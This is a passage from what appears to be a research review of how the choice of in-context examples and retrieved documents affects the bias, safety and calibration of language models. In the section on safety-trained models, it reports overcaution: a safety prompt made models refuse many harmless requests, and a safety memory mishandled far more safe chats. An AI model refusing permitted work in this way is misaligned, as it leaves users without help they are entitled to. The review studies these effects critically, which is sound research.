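Choosing a balanced and varied set of examples can also make the predicted probabilities worse. Jadid, Rezaye Garkani and Mousavi (2026), in *Balanced Adaptive Prototype Selection for Scalable TabPFN Inference on Large-Scale Tabular Data*, chose 512 example rows for TabPFN from a million. Their method gives each class a quota, then looks for rows that are typical of their class, close to the boundary between classes or in dense regions, and removes near-duplicates. The table compares this method with random draws within each class on two physics datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class.

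| Dataset and selection rule | Balanced accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| HIGGS, random within class | 67.0% | 0.030 |
| HIGGS, designed selection | 69.7% | 0.093 |
| SUSY, random within class | 77.9% | 0.014 |
| SUSY, designed selection | 78.2% | 0.038 |

The designed selection's calibration error was about three times as large as that of random draws, though Jadid and colleagues describe its calibration as reliable. The designed selection also had the advantage of averaging predictions from several contexts, which took three times as long. With a single context, its calibration error was 0.106 on HIGGS and 0.056 on SUSY.

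Selecting rows based on their outcomes may explain the difference. A row typical of its class is more likely to be chosen than one with nearly the same features and the opposite outcome, so the chosen rows may make the classes look easier to separate than they are. Inverse probability weights could correct this only if the selection were partly random.

### Causes of selection that the weights leave out

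The WeightedPFN tests were favourable to weighting in one respect, because Xia and colleagues made the deletions themselves and inclusion depended only on variables they could use to estimate the weights. Outside an experiment, unrecorded variables may affect which cases enter the sample.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulated this problem in diagnosing heart conditions from electrocardiograms, using ordinary prediction models. Some diagnoses required a further test, and whether a patient had that test depended on one feature the model was given and another that was hidden from it. This selection reversed the model's ranking of patients. Weights based only on the feature the model was given changed nothing, because patients with the same inputs all got the same weight. Weights that also used the hidden feature restored a useful ranking, with an AUC of 0.638.

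Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, ran a comparable test with real language models. Their study is about evaluation rather than demonstrations. It examines whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before the answer. Unusually, they knew the true value, which helps in judging a correction.

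The models solved arithmetic problems made of linked steps. Pan and Pan then changed an intermediate value and posed the problem again. Suppose the first step is 4 + 3 and the second doubles the result, so the answer is 14. If the edited problem sets the first result to 10, a model that follows the edit will answer 20. Pan and Pan measured how often the models answered the edited problem correctly.

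Some published evaluations count only the cases in which the model solved the original problem. Pan and Pan scored every case, so they could measure how much this filter changes the result. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, followed 50.7% of the edits across 1,000 problems. Among the 515 problems that it had originally solved, it followed 58.1%. The gap of 7.4 percentage points is the selection bias, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 10.4. It can be calculated directly as

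gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where A is 1 if the model followed the edit and C is 1 if it solved the original problem. The gap is zero when the two are uncorrelated.

Pan and Pan then tried to recover the true figure from the solved problems alone. They estimated the chance of solving each problem from its number of editable steps and weighted each solved problem by the inverse of that chance. When they modeled that chance with a logistic curve, the estimate fell from 58.1% to 56.4%, removing 23% of the gap. When they instead used a separate success rate for each number of steps, it fell to 55.5%, removing 34% of the gap. The effective sample size under the logistic weights was 472 out of 515, so a shortage of data wasn't the main problem.

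The results for each number of steps show what the weights missed:

| Editable steps | Problems | Solved originally | Followed the edit, all problems | Followed the edit, solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75% | 92% | 94% |
| 2 | 104 | 66% | 75% | 74% |
| 3 | 232 | 56% | 38% | 41% |
| 5 | 223 | 51% | 43% | 50% |
| 7 | 100 | 42% | 32% | 40% |
| 8 | 123 | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| 11 | 103 | 30% | 55% | 61% |

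The filter keeps too many short problems, and weighting corrects that. But among five-step problems, the model followed the edit more often on those it had solved (50%) than on all of them (43%). Every solved five-step problem has the same weight, so weighting leaves the 50% unchanged. Differences like this, between solved problems and all problems with the same number of steps, account for 57% of the total gap.

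The other 43% comes from differences between short and long problems, but the better set of weights removed only 34%. Weighting restores long problems to their proper share, and the remaining bias is larger among them. The logistic curve did worse partly because it estimated the chance of solving a one-step problem at 68% instead of 75%, which gave too much weight to problems on which the model nearly always followed the edit.

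Pan and Pan don't identify what caused the rest of the gap. Other aspects of difficulty could affect both the original answer and the edited one. The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since the model followed edits more often on 11-step problems than on those with three to eight steps. The gap was 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but 2.4 and 1.6 points for two other models, and those two smaller gaps couldn't be distinguished from zero in those samples.

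They recommend scoring every response whenever the right answer to the edited problem is known, which removes the need for weights. A developer building an example pool can similarly save a random sample of all past cases, including failures. If the pool already contains only successes, weights based on the recorded features may correct as little of the bias as they did here.

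## Evidence from conversation and from document retrieval

A pool of only successes is a flaw if the examples are meant to show what usually happens, but it makes sense if a developer wants to show a chatbot how to behave. Conversation has no fixed list of labels, so researchers have to judge whether a reply is toxic, helpful or faithful to a group's views.

### Safe replies as examples

In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test with a pool of about 42,000 conversations in which one person says something offensive or dangerous and the other replies constructively. For each new conversation, the system added up to ten of these to the prompt, chosen at random, by BM25 or by embedding search. Most tests used Meta's OPT models, which had no safety training.

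More examples made the replies safer at every model size and with every retriever. On new conversations from the same collection as the pool, both kinds of similarity search beat random selection. In a second test, which used single hostile remarks from another source, BM25 did not clearly beat random selection. The table shows the share of OPT-6.7B's replies in the second test that three toxicity classifiers labeled safe.

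| Examples | Main classifier | Hugging Face classifier | ToxiGen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 76.9% | 61.0% |
| Random | 68.3% | 82.7% | 64.5% |
| BM25 | 71.2% | 83.6% | 65.2% |
| Embedding search | 77.6% | 86.1% | 69.2% |

Embedding search still did best, but random examples produced about half as much improvement. Meade and colleagues suggest that a retriever has little to match when given only a single remark. The remarks also came from a different source than the pool, which could have had the same effect.

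Much of the benefit seems to come from showing the model a general way of replying. When Meade and colleagues shuffled the safe replies among the retrieved conversations, so that many no longer answered the remark before them, the model's replies were about as safe as before. Retrieving from a pool of only ten conversations also reduced toxicity substantially.

This pool is an extreme case of selection on outcomes, because it leaves out bad replies. That does no harm here, since the target population is the replies the developer wants, not those people usually give. But the choice of situations can still matter. If the pool had no remarks about disabled people, the retriever would return poorer matches for such remarks. The published scores are overall rates, so they don't show whether replies improved equally for remarks about different groups.

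Human raters also compared replies by OPT-30B with and without ten examples from embedding search, using 150 conversations from each test set:

| Test set and quality | Better with examples | Better without | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection: constructive | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| Same collection: engaging | 35% | 46% | 19% |
| Same collection: coherent | 54% | 14% | 32% |
| Single remarks: constructive | 57% | 14% | 29% |
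| Single remarks: engaging | 54% | 27% | 19% |
| Single remarks: coherent | 50% | 17% | 33% |

Meade and colleagues conclude that the safer replies were no less engaging, but on the first test set the raters more often found the plain model's replies more engaging. Neither result is solid, because agreement between raters was low, at 0.16 and 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Examples worked much better than instructions. Telling OPT-6.7B to be helpful and harmless raised its share of safe replies to single remarks only from 58% to 62%. Giving it examples chosen by embedding search raised the share almost to the 80% reached by Director, a method that trains the model with a safety classifier. In the WinoBias tests on Llama 3, however, direct statements had changed the model's stereotypes more than examples did. The results probably differ because OPT was not trained to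 follow instructions.

A reply can also be bad without being toxic. Given ten examples in its prompt and an input from someone who wanted to die, OPT-6.7B replied that it felt like a burden.

### Models with safety training

Examples have less room to help and more room to do harm when a model already refuses harmful requests. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several prompts on four chat models from 2023 and 2024. One prompt, called Goal, combines a short safety policy with two fixed examples, one of a harmless request that gets an answer and one of a harmful request that gets a refusal. The table shows results without and with this prompt. BBQ is a question-answering test designed to reveal stereotypes, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

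| Model | Harmful requests refused | BBQ accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% → 99.0% | 86.7% → 47.0% | 55.6% → 32.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.5% → 100% | 46.1% → 43.7% | 23.7% → 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% → 94.0% | 83.7% → 50.0% | 45.4% → 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0% → 100% | 94.8% → 65.5% | 63.8% → 22.2% |

The prompt also made models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Mistral's refusal rate on these rose from 9% to 38%, and Llama 2's from 40% to 82%.

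Si and colleagues interpret the lower BBQ scores as increased bias. But the largest model's MMLU score fell below the 25% it would get by guessing, so the prompt seems to disrupt multiple-choice answers in general. That would lower BBQ accuracy even if the model's stereotypes stayed the same. The test also can't separate the effect of the two examples from the effect of the policy that came with them.

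A related approach lets the model build up its own store of safety experience. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) tests such a memory on models that read images. Without the memory, one small model handled 98% of safe chats correctly but only 7% of unsafe ones. With it, the figures were 62% and 59%. The average of the two rose from 52% to 61%, but that average gives safe and unsafe chats equal weight. If 95% of real chats were safe, the share handled correctly would fall from 93% to 62%. The memory could still be worthwhile if mistakes in unsafe chats do much more damage than mistakes in safe ones.

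Chen, Wei and colleagues, in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, propose retrieving safety material to protect models from manipulation. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) reports that a method needing fewer demonstrations produced replies as good as or better than those of fine-tuned models. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) notes that examples of harmful conduct can also shift behaviour towards harm.

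### Examples of a group's values

People disagree about what a good reply is, so some systems retrieve examples of what a particular group prefers. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spica* that ordinary similarity search ignores differences in values between groups. Their retriever accounts for these differences. In a study with 544 people from four demographic groups, they found that it picked examples closer to the observed preferences.

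Collecting each group's judgments is expensive. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) has a model infer the labels for a persona's examples by searching for a set of labels that are consistent with each other. Across four datasets, these labels steered models about as well as human ones. The method relies on what the model learned about people in pretraining, so it may work less well for groups about which the model learned little. These are probably also the groups with the fewest human labels.

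A model can respond strongly to such examples without representing the group well. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against confusing the two and recommends comparing the model's answers, with and without steering, against the same data on the group's views. Suppose 55% of a group supports a policy. If examples from the group move the model's estimate from 50% to 90%, the steering has a large effect but makes the estimate worse.

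Off-the-shelf models may also be poor at learning one person's preferences from examples. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* found that they struggled to learn these preferences from past feedback in the prompt. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to infer a user's preferences from a few labelled choices.

### Changing the bias of the retriever

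There is more evidence on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever supplies the model with documents instead of worked examples. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) divides RAG's fairness problems into those that arise in retrieval and those that arise when the model writes its answer.

*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) measured how the first kind affects the second. It used questions that a model could answer correctly in either of two ways. Some asked the model to name, for example, a famous athlete, and others asked it to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement. The bias score runs from −1, if every answer names a man or takes the liberal side, to 1, if every answer names a woman or takes the conservative side. Retrieved documents get scores on the same scale.

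Kim and colleagues retrained a small embedding model to favour documents about women or with conservative views, and varied the training to make 120 versions. They connected 40 of these to each of six language models, which received only the best-matching document for each question. As the bias of the documents changed, the bias of the answers changed roughly in a straight line. These are some results for the political questions, on which the original embedding model had a bias of −0.43:

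| Model | Bias without documents | Bias with the original retriever | Document bias that balances the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

Llama 8B and Mistral gave balanced answers only when the documents leaned well to the conservative side. On the gender questions, the three Llama models gave balanced answers only when the documents had a bias of 0.32 to 0.38 towards women. A retriever that favoured neither sex would have left their answers skewed towards men. This is clearer evidence of offsetting than the results from the women-only prompts, because Kim and colleagues could vary the bias in small steps.

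They describe the relationship as

R = s · E + L + ε

where R is the bias of the answers, E is the bias of the documents, L is the model's bias without documents, s is its sensitivity to them and ε is everything else. On the political questions, ε is too large to ignore. A line through Llama 405B's two published points gives a bias of about −0.04 with neutral documents, although L is −0.81.

A weighted average, as in the Bayesian account, fits these results better:

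R = w · E + (1 − w) · L

The slopes of the lines imply a weight w of about 1.0 for Llama 405B and 0.6 for Llama 8B. For neutral documents, the weighted average then predicts biases of 0 and −0.34, reasonably close to the lines' values of −0.04 and −0.24. The average fits the gender results poorly, possibly because a document can mention both sexes or neither, which leaves the model to rely on its existing tendencies.

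Retraining did little damage to the retriever. The versions that balanced the answers scored 0.48 to 0.53 on a standard search test, compared with 0.53 for the original. But the right amount of bias depends on the language model, so a developer has to find it with test questions and check it again after changing the model. For some combinations of model and task, Kim and colleagues couldn't balance the answers at all.

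*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends this line of work from one document to several. Its method reorders the search results and selects among them partly at random, rather than retraining the embedding model. If such a system logged each item's probability of selection, it would provide the probabilities needed to compute survey weights.

### Retrieval from a clean store

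An alternative to adjusting the retriever is to remove unfair material from the document store. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 7B, Llama 13B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with stores in which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the items were unfair.

One of their tasks is close to ordinary in-context learning, because the store held labelled records of US students and the models had to predict whether a new student's reading score was high or low. In the unfair records, every girl had a high score and every boy a low one. The models' predictions generally became less fair as the share of such records rose. But even with the clean store, all four models were less fair than with no retrieval.

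If the clean records kept the students' real scores, and the girls read better on average, accurate examples could have widened the gap between the predictions for girls and boys. In that case, a larger demographic parity difference would not show that retrieval had introduced a false stereotype.

Clean stores also made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini less fair in most BBQ categories. The models chose "unknown" less often, and Hu, Guan and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text made them more confident. The selection of items in the store may instead explain the change. The fair items all came from BBQ questions whose context settles the answer, so "unknown" was never the right answer. It therefore had no chance of appearing as an example answer in the prompt, which violates positivity. Although the store contained no stereotyped answers, it was still a skewed sample of the questions the models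 had to answer. In the WinoBias tests, by contrast, adding examples with the answer "Unknown" had reduced bias.

Removing one kind of bias at a time from the document store didn't always work. GPT-4o's answers about race became less fair when the store held biased items about nationality, even though all the items about race were fair. GPT-4o mini showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, tested ordinary sources instead of specially built document collections. They asked seven models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped statements. The table shows how often the models agreed when the retriever supplied three passages from web pages. Contriever is an embedding-based retriever.

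| Model | No documents | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 37.4% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Retrieval raised agreement in the three smallest models and lowered it in the others. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute this difference to model size, but the models also differ in training. Because the right answer to every question is "no", the 1B model's rise in agreement from 2% to 57% may partly reflect a general shift towards saying "yes". Including harmless, true statements in the test would have shown whether it did.

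They also conclude that the choice of retriever matters little, but agreement was higher with Contriever than with BM25 in 12 of 14 comparisons across web pages and Wikipedia. When passages came from Wikipedia, the 1B model agreed with 43% of the statements using Contriever and 17% using BM25. Contriever compares embeddings, while BM25 matches words, so Contriever may be better at finding passages that express a stereotype in different words.

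When Contriever retrieved web pages for Llama 3 8B, asking the model to screen each document for bias before using it cut its agreement from 25% to 4% and barely changed its accuracy on a separate set of factual questions. The same screening raised Mistral's agreement from 40% to 43%. Retraining the retriever to favour documents that led to fairer answers reduced Llama 3 8B's agreement only to between 22% and 25%.

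Studies of harmful requests also find that ordinary documents can change a model's behaviour. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), models given documents still produced many of the unsafe answers they gave without retrieval, along with new ones. The models that were safest without retrieval were mostly also the safest with it. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found that random documents produced the safest answers, partly because models refused more often when they lacked information. A longer prompt alone therefore doesn't make a model unsafe. A Qwen model was the main exception. Documents on the topic of a request led it to give many harmful answers, even when they didn't contain what the request asked for.

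### From documents to demonstrations

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to demonstrations. When a question asks for a famous athlete and the only document is about Simone Biles, the model can copy her name. A demonstration gives the answer to a different case, and it is usually one of several. Documents also seldom come with labels (the student records are an exception), so most of these audits can't show what happens when a retriever favours one outcome.

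The same embedding model can search for documents or for examples, so if it favours material about men, it can skew either kind of prompt. Offsetting this bias should work in both cases, although the amount needed will differ. The missing "unknown" answers are an even more direct warning, because a developer who removes every biased example from a pool may also remove the cases from which a model learns when not to answer.

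Kim and colleagues' experiment would be easy to repeat with demonstrations. A developer could retrain an embedding model to favour one group's records to varying degrees, retrieve eight examples with each version and measure the gap in the predictions. The developer would also have to hold the mix of answers constant.

### Evidence from deployed products

Google Cloud, Microsoft and Snowflake offer example retrieval, so live applications presumably use it. But no published study seems to have measured how it changes the answers that different groups of real users receive. The experiments on conversation and documents described here used prepared test questions.

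Real use differs from these tests in ways that could change the results. Meade and colleagues used conversations of at most two turns, although unsafe requests can emerge much later. They also retrieved examples for every reply, whether or not it needed them, and had a large existing pool to draw from. A new product may start with a few dozen examples and add more whenever a user complains, so the users who complain most would shape the pool.

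A company could measure the effect on its own product without giving anyone a worse answer. For a random 1% of queries, it could run two more prompts in the background, one with randomly chosen examples and one with none, then compare all three answers by user group. A service with 100,000 queries a month would collect 1,000 comparisons. The company would need to know which group each user belonged to.

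## Evidence on calibration

A lender may use a model's probabilities as well as its decisions, for instance by sending every application the model decides with less than 80% confidence to a loan officer. A skewed prompt can distort those probabilities while leaving most decisions unchanged, and fairness measures that only count decisions would not detect this.

### Frequent and recent labels

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested how strongly the labels in a prompt affect a model's answers. They gave GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify new ones, half of which were positive. When the prompt had three positive reviews followed by one negative, the 2.7-billion-parameter version classified nearly 90% of the new reviews as negative, so the last label outweighed the other three. When the prompt had two of each, the model favoured whichever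 label came last.

In a test of factual recall, the same model repeated one of the four answers in the prompt 50% of the time, although one of them was correct only 25% of the time. Pretraining also biased predictions towards common words. In a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Newer models still show some of this bias. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a single example made Microsoft's Phi-4 give the same answer to every question in one test of whether a sentence follows from another. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters on prompts whose examples all had the same label, and accuracy fell to 12% or less. Choosing examples by their similarity to the query can easily produce such a prompt, because the most similar examples often share a label.

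### Correcting with an empty question

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no extra labelled data:

1. Keep the demonstrations, but replace the new review with text that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label. With one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, where an unbiased model would give 50%.
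3. For a real review, divide each label's probability by the one recorded for "N/A".
4. Choose the label with the larger result.

If the model gives a review a 60% chance of being positive, the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. The correction moves the cutoff for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string.

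With four examples, the correction raised the small GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 59% to 80%. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, was already at 94% and barely changed. On news topics, however, it improved from 61% to 86%, and its results varied much less between sets of examples.

These gains from "contextual calibration" are in accuracy, despite the name. Zhao and colleagues explain that they mean calibration in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale, which differs from matching confidence to accuracy. If the corrected values are rescaled to add up to 1, they equal the result of the label-mix adjustment when the model's probabilities for the input "N/A" match the old mix and the new mix is even. In lending, the new mix may not be even.

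The correction was unreliable in later tests. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) tried it on GPT-2 with 30 random sets of four examples, and accuracy varied between sets as much as before. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (2024), the labels were arbitrary numbers that the model had to learn from the prompt, and the correction made GPT-J less accurate. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examined cases in which a model's answers had collapsed onto one label. The correction repaired 10 of 19 cases for Llama 3 and Qwen3.5, but only 6 of 26 for three diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked words over several passes.

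*TriCalRAG* (2026) describes batch calibration, which replaces the "N/A" input with real cases and estimates the bias from the model's average prediction over an unlabelled batch. If only a tenth of the cases in the batch deserve approval, treating the low average as bias would remove a real difference. When examples are retrieved separately for each query, each prompt also has its own bias, and a batch average blends them.

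### Calibration error as the examples change

In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how calibration changed as they added examples. On film reviews, LLaMA-30B's expected calibration error rose from 0.08 with no examples to 0.16 with one, then fell back to 0.08 with eight. Accuracy rose from 61% to 96% over the same range. They describe calibration getting worse and then better as the general pattern, but their results vary by task. On news topics, one example cut the error from 0.26 to 0.04. On commonsense questions, where the model wrote out its reasoning first, the error rose from 0.05 with no examples to 0.23 with one and 0.29 with eight.

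The variety of the examples mattered too. With eight different film reviews in the prompt, LLaMA-7B was 95% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.06. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a single review instead, accuracy fell to 82% or 61%, depending on how they repeated it, and the error rose to 0.11 or 0.22.

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) provide the best recent comparison of selection rules in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*. They tested four instruction-tuned models on up to eight tasks, including medical questions, toxicity detection and deciding when to call a software tool. The table shows the average calibration error in percentage points, before and after their correction, CalibFormer.

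| Model | Random examples | Similar examples | Random, corrected | Similar, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 18.3 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 10.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.2 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Similarity search had the lower calibration error in 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task. If an unrepresentative prompt were the main cause of miscalibration, one would expect the opposite. A likely reason is that these models are overconfident and similar examples make them more accurate. If a model is always 90% confident, raising its accuracy from 65% to 75% cuts the error from 25 points to 15. The exception was a task about product reviews, where similar examples made calibration worse for three of the four models.

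CalibFormer uses the demonstrations as a small test set. The language model predicts each demonstration's answer from the ones before it. A separate network with 0.6 million parameters then compares those predictions with the true answers to estimate the chance that the model's answer to the new question is right. Dhar and colleagues trained this network once, on three other models and ten other tasks.

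Most of the benefit comes from using the demonstrations this way, and temperature scaling, a much simpler method that adjusts all of a model's confidence by one factor, works nearly as well. When Dhar and colleagues fitted that factor to the same correct and incorrect answers, Phi-4-mini's error with random examples fell from 25.7 to 9.1. Neither method changes which answer the model gives, so a model that has come to give the same label to every input will express less confidence but still make the same mistakes.

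By contrast, a correction that estimated label bias by hiding each demonstration in turn raised Phi-4-mini's average error from 25.7 to 27.8. Overconfidence is a more likely explanation than unrepresentative demonstrations, since shifting probability from one label to another doesn't reduce it. Dhar and colleagues suggest that such corrections do harm when the demonstrations aren't representative, but this test drew its demonstrations at random, so they would be unrepresentative only by chance. Averaging the predictions over five orders of the same examples, which should weaken the influence of the last label, lowered the error only to 21.4.

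All these figures use the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answer words, but a developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether three examples make this stated confidence more accurate. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. For gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, the score improved from 0.0247 to 0.0237 on school mathematics but worsened from 0.1204 to 0.1217 on trivia. Two other models showed the same pattern, and Qwen3-8B worsened the most on trivia, from 0.246 to 0.272.

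The way a developer asks for a probability can affect calibration more than the examples do. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, asked models whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, without giving any examples. GPT-4o mini's calibration error was 0.24 when they used the probabilities of its multiple-choice answers and 0.05 when they asked it to state the probability as a number. They also found that instruction tuning generally made the multiple-choice probabilities worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found mixed results, with calibration worse in five of eight tuned models and better in three.

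### Balancing the prompt or adjusting the output

A developer who knows that the prompt has the wrong mix of labels can change the prompt or adjust the probabilities afterwards. Suppose 80% of approved loan applicants and 20% of refused ones have a guarantor, and the retriever picks approvals three times as often as refusals. The table shows the chance of approval a model would give if it learned these rates perfectly from its examples. "Balanced" means equal numbers of approvals and refusals, drawn at random within each outcome.

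| True approval rate | Guarantor | Correct chance | Skewed prompt | Balanced prompt | Skewed prompt, adjusted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 80% | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | No | 20% | 43% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | Yes | 31% | 57% | 80% | 31% |
| 10% | No | 3% | 8% | 20% | 3% |

When the lender approves half of its applicants, balancing the examples and applying the statistical adjustment give the same result. When it approves only 10%, balancing is worse than leaving the examples skewed, because the average prediction is 36% with the balanced prompt and 21% with the skewed one. The adjustment works in both cases because it shifts predictions toward the true approval rate.

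The developer can also combine them by balancing the prompt and then adjusting the output to reflect a 10% approval rate instead of 50%. This also gives 31% and 3%. It may suit a short prompt better, because eight examples drawn at the true rate would often include no approvals.

Medical statisticians have documented the harm from balancing outcomes in the training data of ordinary prediction models. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 2022 work in which van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this for logistic regression. The models strongly overestimated the probability of the rarer outcome and ranked patients no better than models trained on the original data. In 2025, Carriero and colleagues extended this to machine-learning methods and found that recalibrating afterwards didn't always undo the harm. Moving the decision cutoff adjusts the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms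 just as well as balancing does, without changing the probabilities.

Whether an adjustment can undo the balancing depends on how the developer balanced the data. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the label-mix formula repaired the probabilities after random removal of common cases, but not after SMOTE, a method that creates artificial records of the rarer class. The formula assumes that balancing doesn't change what the records within each class look like, and SMOTE does change this. Drawing four approvals and four refusals at random resembles random removal. The formula may fail if the developer instead chooses the nearest or most typical records. In the physics tests with TabPFN, choosing typical rows roughly tripled the calibration error.

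*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) compares ways to correct for class imbalance in TabPFN-2.5 on 11 datasets. The rarer class made up 5% to 30% of the in-context examples but always half of the test cases. Lowering the probability cutoff for predicting the rarer class from 50% to that class's share of the examples raised accuracy, averaged over the two classes, from 71% to 79%. Removing examples of the more common class until the classes were equal in size raised it to 78%, while duplicating examples of the rarer class lowered it to 62%.

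McDowell and colleagues also report that TabPFN is well calibrated with balanced examples and biased towards the common class otherwise. But their test cases were split evenly between the classes, so even a model that drew perfect inferences from unbalanced examples would look biased. If 5% of the examples are positive, the best estimate is that about 5% of new cases will be positive too. The result is therefore weak evidence about calibration in a population as unbalanced as the examples. The tests of WeightedPFN didn't measure calibration, so they can't resolve this either.

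### Calibration within groups

Researchers have measured calibration separately by group, mostly without varying the examples. Of the 17 language models that Cruz and colleagues tested on census incomes, Mixtral 8x22B had the largest racial gap. It scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. For Yi 34B, the gap was 0.13. The other models' gaps were less striking, and some models without instruction tuning erred in the opposite direction.

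*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found a larger difference between languages, with Llama 3's calibration error averaging 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured calibration error by gender in sentences where a model must identify whom a pronoun refers to. In models with 8 and 14 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek's outputs, a lower error for women came with a higher one for men, which an overall average would hide.

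No published study seems to have measured how the selection rule changes calibration within groups, but the skin-lesion tests imply that it can. When the labels in the prompt pushed the predicted malignancy rates for two groups 30 points apart, even though the true rates were equal, at least one predicted rate must have been off by 15 points or more. Xu and colleagues advise developers to match the label rates in the prompt to those in the target population, both overall and within each group. This is better than using equal numbers of each label if the developer knows the population's rates and the prompt has enough examples to reproduce them.

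### Why equal calibration and equal errors conflict

A model can be perfectly calibrated within each group and still be unfair by other measures. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that three fairness conditions can all hold only if the groups have the same base rate (the share of positive outcomes) or the model predicts perfectly. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group. The second is that the average score of people with a positive outcome is the same in every group, and the third is the same requirement for people with a negative outcome. The last two extend equal error rates from yes-or-no decisions to probabilities.

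The proof is short. Take a group of N people, μ of whom have a positive outcome. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to μ. Let y be the average score of the people with a positive outcome and x the average for the rest. Then

(N − μ) · x + μ · y = μ

Writing p for the base rate μ/N, this becomes

x = (1 − y) · p / (1 − p)

If two groups have the same x and y, they must also have the same p, unless y is 1, in which case x is 0 and the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

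This conflict does not appear on a balanced test set. Suppose again that a model flags 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners, among both women and men. On a balanced test set, scores of 80% for the people it flags and 20% for the rest meet all three conditions. High incomes are rarer in the Adult training records, especially among women, so the score for flagged people must fall to 64% for men and 33% for women to be calibrated on those records.

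With a cutoff of 50%, the model would then identify 80% of the high-earning men and none of the high-earning women. Lowering the cutoff for women to 20% would make the error rates equal again and leave the probabilities calibrated. But a man and a woman with the same 33% chance of a high income would get different decisions, and a lender might not be allowed to use different cutoffs for women and men.
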